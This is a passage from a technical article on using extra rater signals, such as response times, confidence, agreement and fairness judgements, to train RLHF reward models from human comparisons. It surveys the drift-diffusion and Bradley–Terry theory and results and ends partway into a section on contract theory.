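# Using extra evaluator signals to train reward models from human comparisons

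## What a comparison records and what it leaves out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people would like more. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, and no staff could read every answer a language model produces in training. They usually train it on comparisons. A person called a rater (or an annotator, labeler or evaluator) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer fits the model's scores to many such picks.

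A comparison can provide more information than the rater's choice. Raters differ in how quickly they answer and how much expertise they have, and people who judge the same pair may disagree. An extra signal is anything recorded about a comparison or its rater other than which response won. Researchers have proposed several ways of using these signals to train reward models. Whether a signal helps depends on what information it adds to the choice and what else affects the signal. The dislike of unequal outcomes, a common human trait, can make a signal misleading even when it carries real information.

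### From a choice to a score

The reward model is part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as learning the objective from people, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning relies on a reward function that a designer specified in advance. RLHF usually involves learning the reward first, then using it to train a policy, the model whose behaviour the procedure is meant to shape.

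OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-known early case, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its three training steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Second, the contractors ranked model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those preferences. Third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored higher.

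Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives an example of a comparison where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the first, and the dataset gains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

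To get from such records to scores, developers need an assumption about how reward produces choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

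Suppose the reward model scores the Rayleigh answer 1.4 and the vague one 0.2. The gap is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the Rayleigh answer about 77% of the time. A gap of zero gives an even chance, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

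The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it. OpenAI therefore had to set a zero point for InstructGPT by hand, shifting the scores so that the example answers written by its contractors averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

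Training means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the example the loss is $-\ln 0.77$, or about 0.26. If the rater had picked the vague answer, the loss would have been about 1.46, and training would have pulled the two scores together much more strongly than it now pushes them apart. Minimizing the average loss over the dataset is logistic regression on reward differences. Rankings can be split into pairs and used the same way. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ties need a convention. Christiano and colleagues, whose raters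 compared video clips one or two seconds long, counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and dropped any pair the rater could not compare.

The finished reward model then takes the rater's place. In the reinforcement-learning step, developers adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

the average score of its responses minus a penalty, of weight $\lambda$, for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that it started as. Lambert also describes a simpler use, rejection sampling, in which developers generate responses, keep those with high scores and fine-tune on them. Either way the language model moves towards whatever scores well, mistakes included.

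### What one choice does not show

The most obvious thing a comparison leaves out is preference strength, meaning how much better the rater finds the chosen response. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices do not reveal which preference is stronger. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a slight preference for the better outcome may not justify a gamble that a strong preference would. It also helps predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If a rater strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

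The Bradley–Terry model represents the strength of a preference as the size of the gap between the two answers' rewards, but it has to infer that size from how often raters choose each answer. If 100 raters judged the sky pair and 77 chose the Rayleigh answer, the loss would be lowest at a gap of $\ln(77/23)$, about 1.2. Large preference datasets typically hold one judgement of each pair, and the loss on a single judgement keeps falling as the gap grows. The pair alone therefore can't determine the size of the gap, and the model has to estimate it from similar pairs.

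Even a split of 77 to 23 has more than one reading, because a choice also depends on the rater's reliability. A common model multiplies the reward gap $\Delta r$ by a factor $\kappa$ for the rater, so the choice probability becomes $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta r)$. A gap of 1.2 with $\kappa = 1$ then predicts the same choices as a gap of 2.4 with $\kappa = 0.5$, so we cannot tell from one rater's choices whether the rater is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this Boltzmann-rational form to model annotator competence and learn rewards and reliability together. Christiano and colleagues used a blunter correction. They assumed that every rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people keep making some errors even on easy pairs. This lowers the prediction in the sky example from 77%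 to 74% and caps it at 95% however large the gap.

Inattention can also bias choices in a consistent direction. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the deliberative reward, which is the evaluation a person would reach after processing everything relevant, from the label, which depends on what the person attended to. A rater who skims may favour the response that sounds more confident, and collecting more labels from raters who skim in the same way would not correct this bias.

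The formula also doesn't record whose preference a choice reflects, because the reward $r(x,y)$ has no index for the person. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, their choices split evenly and the fitted reward gap between short and long answers is near zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. InstructGPT's labelers were also not the customers who wrote the prompts, so they had to guess what those customers meant.

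A comparison also leaves out the reasons for the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as a many-sided judgement compressed into one relative preference, where the chosen response may be only slightly better along a dimension that nobody stated. The Rayleigh answer could have been chosen for its accuracy or its tone. The chosen response may not even be correct, since both responses in a pair can be wrong and one less wrong than the other, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*.

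A rater may also choose without having a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labels on a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the rater partly constructs during the task, to answers that reflect no preference. All these labels enter the dataset in the same format and, by default, with the same weight.

### Signals that could fill the gaps

Six kinds of extra signal come up repeatedly as remedies.

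| Extra signal | How developers collect it | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence or strength | The rater marks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or reports how sure they are | Preference strength |
| Response time | The interface logs the seconds between showing the pair and the rater's answer | Preference strength |
| Agreement | Several raters judge the same pair, and the developer computes the share who made the same choice | Preference strength, or a sign of divided tastes |
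| Identity and group metadata | The platform attaches a rater ID and time of day to each choice; a questionnaire adds expertise and demographic group | Reliability, and whose taste it was |
| Ratings by attribute | The rater scores or flags each response for qualities such as truthfulness or harm | The reason for the choice |
| Fairness judgements | The rater flags a response as unfair to a group, or ranks ways of dividing money with another person | The part that fairness played in the choice |

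Existing datasets already contain much of this material. InstructGPT's labelers scored each output's quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether it contained a hallucination and whether it denigrated a protected class. MultiPref, a public dataset that Kaufmann and Keim's team used for ResponseRank, has four annotations per comparison from workers of differing expertise. The annotations record whether a preference is slight or clear, separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and written justifications. The annotations used in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) include a choice between responses, labels for whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and a free-text rationale. Yet developers often discard this detail before training. Lambert cites Anthropic's early work, where raters marked their preferences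 on an eight-point scale but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred.

The signals differ in how much money and effort they take to collect. Measuring agreement multiplies the number of judgements to pay for, and a strength scale requires raters to put in more effort and to know how strong their own preferences are. Graded labels are also open to more kinds of error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) observes that noise can distort them by varying amounts, whereas it can only flip a binary label. Recording response time costs almost nothing. Researchers usually justify treating it as a measure of preference strength with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a boundary, so stronger preferences produce faster answers.

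### Four assumptions

Under Holmström's informativeness principle, a theorem in economics, an optimal incentive contract uses every signal that adds information about the agent's action. The similar conclusion that a developer should use every available signal to train a reward model requires four assumptions.

1. The signal adds to the choice: once the developer knows which response won, the signal still narrows down the size of the gap, the rater's reliability or the reason. This fails if a rater ticks "clearly better" on every pair.
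2. The developer knows how the signal relates to preference, or at least that the relation is monotone, so that more of one always goes with more (or always with less) of the other. This fails if a rater answers fast both when the preference is strong and when they are bored and guessing.
3. Using the signal does not change it. This fails if raters learn that confident answers earn a bonus and begin to report confidence they do not have.
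4. The judgement depends only on what the model receives as input. This fails if a rater marks down a response because they know its writer earns twice their own pay, while the model receives only the text.

Careful design can relax some of these assumptions. ResponseRank, for instance, needs the relation in the second assumption to be monotone only within a stratum, which is a group of comparable judgements such as those of a single rater. Across raters, the relation can fail because a slow reader may take longer to judge a pair when their preference is firm than a fast reader does when theirs is weak.

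The fourth assumption is harder to satisfy because it covers everything about the rater's situation that the record omits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labels that shift as a rater's state changes during annotation. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds that a single reward number also absorbs the effects of culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison. A model of the rater that omits or misstates one of these influences is misspecified, and it will attribute that influence to something it does include, usually the text of the responses.

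### Inequity aversion

The rater who resents the writer's pay shows inequity aversion, a preference against unequal outcomes. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave it the form that most of the later argument needs. For two people, $i$ and $j$, with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the utility of person $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max\{x_j - x_i,\,0\} - \beta_i \max\{x_i - x_j,\,0\}.$$

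The person values their own payoff but loses $\alpha_i$ in utility for every dollar they are behind the other person and $\beta_i$ for every dollar they are ahead. With $\alpha_i = 0.5$, a rater who receives \$10 while a colleague receives \$14 has a utility of $10 - 0.5 \times 4 = 8$. The same rater would prefer that both receive \$9, which gives a utility of 9. An observer who knew only the rater's own payoffs would see someone turn down a dollar and might conclude that the rater prefers less money.

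Alpha measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and Fehr and Schmidt put no upper limit on it. Someone with $\alpha_i = 4$ who is behind would be just willing to give up \$1 to make the other person lose \$1.25, because this shrinks the gap by 25 cents, and four times 25 cents makes up for the dollar.

Beta measures how much a person dislikes being ahead. At $\beta_i = 0.5$, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, because the transfer narrows the gap by two dollars. At $\beta_i = 1$, they would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they require $\beta_i < 1$. They also assume $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$, because they think people generally mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They set $\beta_i \ge 0$, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead, although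 they believe such people exist.

Applying the formula to raters requires deciding whom a rater compares themselves with, and on what payoff. For laboratory games, Fehr and Schmidt could take the other players as the reference group and an equal split as the fair outcome. Outside the laboratory, they leave both to be settled by evidence. A rater might consider a fellow rater's wage, the company's revenue or the benefit that a response gives its user. The formula also includes only differences between person $i$ and others, not differences among the others. Neither alpha nor beta therefore describes the fairness judgement of a rater who rejects a response because it treats two strangers unequally.

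## What theory says an extra signal can recover

The main argument for recording extra signals assumes that the developer has the right model of the rater. It rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951 and 1953. The theorem compares experiments, a word that covers any source of data whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Here the state is what raters prefer. One experiment records only their choices, and a richer one records choices and response times. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three conditions and notes that each implies the others:

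- Someone holding the richer data could produce the poorer data from it by adding noise.
- Every decision strategy that the poorer data allow, the richer data allow too.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior beliefs and any loss function, does at least as well with the richer data.

Deleting the response times counts as adding noise, so the three conditions hold and a free signal cannot hurt a Bayesian. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) treats it as a basic requirement on any measure of information that seeing $X$ and $Y$ is more informative than seeing $X$ alone. The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain, since the signal may add no information beyond the choice. It also doesn't rank every pair of experiments. Blackwell's order ranks choice with response time above choice alone, but it may not rank choice with response time against choice with stated confidence.

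The guarantee covers only Bayesians, meaning people who know how probable each signal is in each state, update their beliefs accordingly and take the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a developer must choose between responses A and B, and thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better, meaning that raters on the whole prefer it. Picking A is wrong 30% of the time. The developer then gets a signal that points to the better response 60% of the time. When it points to B, the chance that A is better is still $0.28/0.46$, or 61%, so a Bayesian picks A whatever the signal and is still wrong 30% of the time. A developer who believes the signal is 90% accurate computes 21% instead and switches to B. This developer follows the signal every time and is wrong 40% of the time.

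*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes the same failure in people who overreact to evidence, for whom some information can be strictly worse than none. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that, under a given decision rule, more informative data can hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is not concave in the belief. The expected loss of any one action is linear in the belief, so always taking the best action gives the minimum of several linear functions, which is concave. More informative data spread beliefs out towards certainty, which never raises the average of a concave function. A rule that picks the wrong action at some beliefs has a loss above that minimum there, so its loss may not be concave, and more informative data can then raise its average. A developer who fits a reward model with the wrong account of a signal is using such a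 rule, so they can rely on Blackwell's theorem only as far as their model of the rater is correct.

### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, which Kaufmann and colleagues also cite in support of ResponseRank, a rater compares responses A and B as follows.

1. A running tally of evidence starts at zero.
2. The tally drifts at a constant speed $v$ while random noise pushes it up and down. The drift $v$ is the rater's utility difference between A and B, positive if they prefer A. For raters who care about inequality, it would include that too.
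3. The rater stops as soon as the tally reaches $b$ or $-b$, and chooses A at $b$ or B at $-b$.
4. The response time $T$ is the time the tally took to get there.

In symbols the tally is $W_t = vt + B_t$, where $B_t$ is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by one per unit of time. The boundary $b$ represents caution. A rater with a higher boundary waits for more evidence, so they take longer and choose more consistently. The chance of choosing A and the mean response time are

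$$P(A) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v},$$

with $\mathbb{E}[T] = b^2$ when $v = 0$. Anyone who ignores the time is left with the first formula, which is the Bradley–Terry model with $2b$ in place of the reliability factor $\kappa$. With $b = 1$ the two formulas give these values:

| Utility difference $v$ | Chance of choosing A | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
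| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Response time adds most on easy pairs, where nearly everyone makes the same choice. In the table, when the difference grows from 2 to 4, the share choosing A barely rises because it is already near its maximum, but the mean time halves. Choices are more informative when the difference is small. Between 0 and 0.5, the share rises by 23 points while the mean time hardly changes.

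Time can also separate a careful rater with a mild preference from a careless rater with a strong one. Choices alone reveal only the product $bv$. Code a choice of A as $Z = 1$ and a choice of B as $Z = -1$, so that $\mathbb{E}[Z] = \tanh(bv)$. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{v}{b}.$$

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) points out that a developer who knows both $bv$ and $v/b$ can solve for $v$ and $b$. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 1.2 with $\kappa = 1$ and a gap of 2.4 with $\kappa = 0.5$ both gave a 77% chance of choosing the same answer, but their mean response times in the drift-diffusion model are 0.22 and 0.056, a fourfold difference.

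In the basic model, choice and time are independent for a given $v$ and $b$, so mistakes should take as long as correct answers. In some difficult laboratory tasks, however, mistakes are faster. Psychologists account for this by letting the tally start at a random point instead of zero. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan prove that the ratio still equals $v/b$ for any distribution of starting points that averages zero.

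### Gains when raters share one taste

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn the ratio into a training loss for reward models. They assume that all raters share one reward function and, in the main analysis, that $b = 1$. For a pair of responses $x$, the reward gap is then $v(x) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid x]/\mathbb{E}[T \mid x]$. Datasets rarely contain enough judgements of one pair to average, so the developer first trains a model $t(x)$ to predict the mean time. If the developer then fits $v(x)$ by simply minimising the average of $(Z - v(x)\,t(x))^2$, any error in $t(x)$ directly distorts the reward. For example, if $t(x)$ is 10% too high, the fitted gap is about 9% too small.

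Their alternative adds a correction that uses a rough first estimate of the gap, $\tilde v(x)$, which can come from ordinary training on choices:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Z - (T - t(x))\,\tilde v(x) - v(x)\,t(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

If the true mean time is $t_0$ and the true gap is $v_0$, the value of $v$ that minimises this loss for a given pair is

$$v = v_0 + \frac{(t - t_0)(\tilde v - v_0)}{t}.$$

The remaining error is the product of the errors in the two first-stage estimates, so it is zero if either estimate is right and small if both are roughly right. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

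For reward functions that are linear in the features of a response, Sawarni and colleagues prove that their estimator, which uses response times as well as choices, always has a smaller large-sample variance than training on choices alone. The advantage grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. When all $n$ judgements concern one pair of responses with a reward gap of $v$, the variance is $\cosh^2(v)/n$ with choices alone and $v/(n\tanh v)$ with response times added. To reach the same precision, training on choices alone needs 18% more judgements at a gap of 0.5, almost seven times as many at a gap of 2, and about 186 times as many at a gap of 4. For neural networks and other non-linear reward models, they prove a bound on the error in which mistakes from the first stage of estimation appear only in higher-order terms.

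Echenique, Fallah and Jordan use a simpler loss, the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}T g^2 - Z g$, where $g$ is the model's guess at $v/b$. For a single observation, the minimum is at $g = Z/T$. With linear rewards in $d$ features, they prove a bound on the expected squared error in the drift that shrinks as $1/n$, so doubling the data halves the bound. They note that ordinary logistic regression on choices also reaches order $1/n$, so the rate alone is not an argument for recording time. Unlike their bound, the one for logistic regression includes a factor $\kappa$ (unrelated to the rater's reliability) that becomes large when the choices carry little information about some combination of features.

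These guarantees apply to people only as far as the drift-diffusion model describes how they choose, and most of the experiments don't test whether it does. Sawarni and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times from an existing reward model. The orthogonal loss gave clearly lower error than training on choices alone, which confirms the mathematics. Smaller simulations with an unknown boundary also show how much of the improvement comes from using time and how much from the correction. At $b = 2.5$, the mean squared error was 20.2 for choices alone, 13.2 for the uncorrected loss and 10.1 for the corrected one. Regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, was 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309 respectively, so most of the improvement in choosing the better response came from using time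 at all.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan ran an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They fitted the model to 100 choices from each participant and predicted the next 40 with an average error of 6%, lower than that of a model trained without response times. The model that used response times also estimated that participants were more patient.

With text, the recorded time also includes reading, because the clock starts when the pair appears. Psychologists count reading as non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues show that a small error in subtracting non-decision time has only a higher-order effect on their estimate, but they treat it as a constant and acknowledge that with language it may depend on the text. A developer who subtracts the same two seconds for a one-line answer and a two-page answer would still mistake long reading for weak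 preference.

### Why pooled choices do not reveal average utility

The guarantees so far assume that raters have the same preferences. Suppose instead that 70% of raters prefer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer B by 2, and that every rater has a boundary of 1.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 70% | 30% |
| Utility difference | A by 0.5 | B by 2 |
| Chance of choosing A | 73.1% | 1.8% |
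| Mean response time | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Average utility favours B, because $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 2 = -0.25$. But raters choose A $0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018$, or about 51.7%, of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with the correct boundary would therefore fit a utility difference of 0.034 in favour of A. More data would not correct the error, because a population in which everyone preferred A by 0.034 would choose it just as often. The error arises because the logistic curve levels off as it approaches 100%, so a minority rater's preference, which is four times as strong as a majority rater's, does not have a proportionally larger effect on the choices.

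The developer might not want average utility, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend it as the target for a single model that has to serve everyone. They divide raters into types, each with its own reward function, and ask which ways of combining the rewards give the same ranking of responses for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant (an affine combination) does. This rules out judging each response by the person who likes it least. Among the weighted sums, they choose the average because unequal weights would need a special justification.

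Choices from anonymous raters cannot identify that average, and standard training instead learns a ranking by Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that it also applies to RLHF. When all raters share the same preferences, the Borda ranking and the reward ranking agree.

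When raters have mixed tastes, average reward and Borda count can rank responses differently, even if the differences in taste look harmless. In one example, one type of rater gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4. A second type gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third gives 0, 1 and 0. With equal numbers of each type, short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against short ones and the same share against long ones, so the Borda count puts them first, although no type strongly prefers them.

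A Borda ranking also depends on the mix of alternatives in the developer's dataset. Shirali and colleagues give a case with three responses whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second, even with unlimited data. They found the same pattern in answers from 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the option next to it had the highest Borda count, even though no group ranked it first. Changing the mix of alternatives changed which option had the highest Borda count.

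Information about raters can help, but Shirali and colleagues prove that using it involves a trade-off for methods that, like DPO, skip the reward model. If two judgements come from the same person, the developer can make an approximate correction. If every type of rater labels every pair, there is a loss that converges to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. No loss of this kind can use the remaining pairs and still converge to the right policy. In the 70/30 example, one majority and one minority rater would agree on a pair only 28% of the time, so the developer would discard 72% of the data. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding data, but takes more training and storage.

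### Recovering the average from anonymous answers

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead keep the raters anonymous. In the 70/30 example, minority raters answer in 0.48 on average and majority raters in 0.92, which reflects the minority's stronger preference. The developer doesn't know each rater's group but can see that choices of B come faster, after 0.65 on average against 0.92 for choices of A.

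The developer has to account for time in each answer separately. Dividing the pooled mean choice by the pooled mean time, as one would if all raters shared a taste, gives $0.034/0.79 = 0.043$, which still favours A. That ratio always has the same sign as the vote, so using it can never reverse the result.

Echenique and colleagues therefore multiply each choice by a weight $w_b(T)$ that depends on how long it took, and average the results:

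$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i), \qquad w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 0}\big(\tfrac{c_k^2}{t}-1\big)e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k\ge 0}(-1)^k c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)b.$$

The formula gives faster answers more weight. With $b = 1$, the weight is 3.0 for an answer after 0.25 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after 1 unit, and nearly zero after 2 units. The paper's first theorem is that, for a rater with utility difference $v$, the weighted choice averages exactly $v$. No other smooth weight does this for all values of $v$. The result holds for each rater, so it also holds for the average of any mixture of raters, even if each of them answers only once. In the example, the mean weight is 1.08 for a majority rater and 2.07 for a minority rater, and the estimate is $-0.25$, the true average.

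Computing the weights requires the boundary $b$, which the developer does not know. Theorems 2 and 3 show how to estimate it from the average of $e^{-\lambda T}$. When $\lambda$ is large, only the fastest answers contribute much to this average, and their speed depends mainly on how far the tally had to travel and hardly on the drift. The logarithm of the average, divided by $-\sqrt{2\lambda}$, approaches $b$ as $\lambda$ grows, and combining two values of $\lambda$ removes most of the remaining bias. Theorem 4 shows that the estimate of the average utility difference still converges to the true value when the developer uses the estimated boundary. Theorem 5 extends this result to many pairs, assuming utilities are linear in known features. The developer treats each weighted choice as a noisy measurement of the utility difference and runs an ordinary regression.

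These theorems remove a limit on how well a developer can do with choices alone. In the worst case, by a bound that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025, the best option has at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times the average utility of the option that a choice-only method picks, however much data it has. Here $\beta$ corresponds to $2b$. The bound is about 1.3 for $\beta = 2$ and 5 for $\beta = 10$. With response times the ratio falls to 1 as the data grow, provided the model is right. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a parallel conclusion for models that adapt to a new group of people from examples in the prompt: choices alone are not enough in general, and choices with response times are. It assumes that the boundaries are fixed and known.

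In simulations by Echenique and colleagues, with up to ten million observations, the error of the response-time estimator kept falling while that of the choice-only Bradley–Terry estimator levelled off. The remaining error was sometimes small. In one setting, where utility differences were spread evenly from $-0.25$ to $0.75$ around a mean of 0.25, the choice-only estimate settled at about 0.22, which has the right sign. The gain from response time is largest when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority, as in the 70/30 example.

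The test on people used the same kind of payment choices as the 2025 paper. Ninety-eight participants made 13,793 choices between an amount from \$0.50 to \$9.50 today and \$10 after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant and used the average of the 98 results as the target. They then drew up to 5,000 choices, without identifying who made them, and estimated the relative weight that participants gave to money and delay. They scored each estimate by its cosine similarity to the target, which equals 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The response-time estimator reached about 0.998, an error of about 3.6 degrees, while the choice-only model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees.

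That is a real improvement, but on a small error and in a task with only two numerical features and no text. The target also came from choices. Participants with a higher boundary choose more consistently, so they get larger fitted weights and have more influence on the target. The target is therefore the true average only if everyone has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues write that the experiment is "not an identification claim", and take it as evidence that response time carries some information about average preferences even when the model is only approximate.

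### When raters differ in caution

Because the boundary is common, the estimator can treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. But raters may also answer fast because they take less care. Wang and Zaman's *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) polled 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone picked the item they preferred from pairs of mathematicians, films, musicians or landmarks. The online workers took 2.11 seconds on average and the students 3.18. The workers' choices were also closer to random, with the less popular item winning 30% of the time against 21% among students. A lower boundary would produce both differences, whereas a stronger preference would make choices faster but less random.

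The link between response time and preference held within each group, but comparing an online worker's time with a student's would have been misleading. Students took about two seconds to choose between Gauss and l'Hôpital, where 89% chose Gauss, and 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, where the vote was close. The link was weaker among the workers. Wang and Zaman report correlations of 0.84 for students and 0.55 for workers in their text, but 0.74 and 0.35 in a table.

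Echenique and colleagues acknowledge the problem and find that if boundaries vary, their estimate of the common boundary falls to the lowest one in the population, because the estimate depends on the fastest answers. They argue that the result stays approximately accurate if the boundaries lie in a narrow range.

The estimator can be badly wrong when raters' boundaries vary widely. Suppose 70% of raters are careful, with a boundary of 1, and prefer A by 0.5. The other 30% are in a hurry, with a boundary of 0.5, and prefer B by 0.5. Average utility favours A by 0.2, and A gets 62.5% of the choices. With enough data, the estimated boundary falls to 0.5. The estimator then measures the hurried raters' preference correctly but gives almost no weight to the careful raters' slower answers, so it estimates their preference as about 0.06 instead of 0.5. The estimated average is about $-0.11$, so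 adding response time favours B when counting votes would have correctly favoured A.

Even unlimited data on choices and response times also cannot show how the size of one rater's utilities compares with another's. If one rater's utility differences, noise and boundary are all twice as large as another's, the first rater's tally follows the same path at double the scale, so both make the same choices at the same speeds. The model makes their utilities comparable only by setting everyone's noise to 1. A developer who averages utilities across raters this way is relying on an assumption that response times cannot confirm.

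Echenique and colleagues suggest sorting raters by something the developer has recorded, such as the task, the interface or the demographic group, and estimating a boundary for each group. That would work for Wang and Zaman's students and online workers if raters within each group were about equally careful. But the developer would then need metadata about raters as well as their response times, which removes part of the method's appeal. A developer cannot estimate a separate boundary for each person from one answer per rater, but could do so from repeated answers linked by a rater ID. Wang and Zaman's own model does something similar by estimating how engaged each user is.

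Reading time also complicates the boundary estimate. Even a constant delay before the tally starts makes the original estimate grow without limit, so Echenique and colleagues derive a corrected version that uses three values of $\lambda$. For delays that depend on the length of the responses, they propose adding length as a feature in the drift. But drift pushes the tally towards one response, while reading two long responses delays the choice whichever one is chosen. If both responses are equally long, the difference in length is zero, so the added feature doesn't correct for the time spent reading them.

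## What contract theory says about using every informative signal

Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, published in 1979, is about using data to decide what to pay someone, whereas Blackwell's theorem is about using data to make a decision. The principle comes from work on the principal–agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent to do work that the principal cannot watch. Profit depends on luck as well as the agent's effort, so a low profit does not prove that the agent was idle.

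1. The principal offers a wage schedule $w(x)$, which sets the wage for each level of profit $x$.
2. The agent accepts if the offer is worth at least as much to them as the best alternative elsewhere.
3. The agent chooses an effort level $e$, which costs them $c(e)$ in utility.
4. Profit turns out to be $x$, with probability density $f(x \mid e)$. The agent receives $w(x)$ and the principal keeps the rest.

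The agent's utility is $u(w) - c(e)$. The agent is risk averse, so each extra dollar adds less to $u$ than the one before. The principal cares only about expected profit after wages. The best schedule has to persuade the agent to accept and also make the desired effort the agent's own best choice. For a self-interested agent, Englmaier and Wambach (2002), in *Contracts and Inequity Aversion*, give the well-known condition that it satisfies at every level of profit:

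$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_e(x \mid e)}{f(x \mid e)}.$$

The left side rises with the wage. The terms $\lambda$ and $\mu$ on the right measure how much the acceptance and effort requirements reduce the principal's payoff, and $f_e$ is the rate at which the density changes with effort. The fraction is therefore positive at profit levels that become more likely when the agent works harder, and the principal pays more at those levels. If the principal could see effort, $\mu$ would be zero and the wage would be the same at every profit level.

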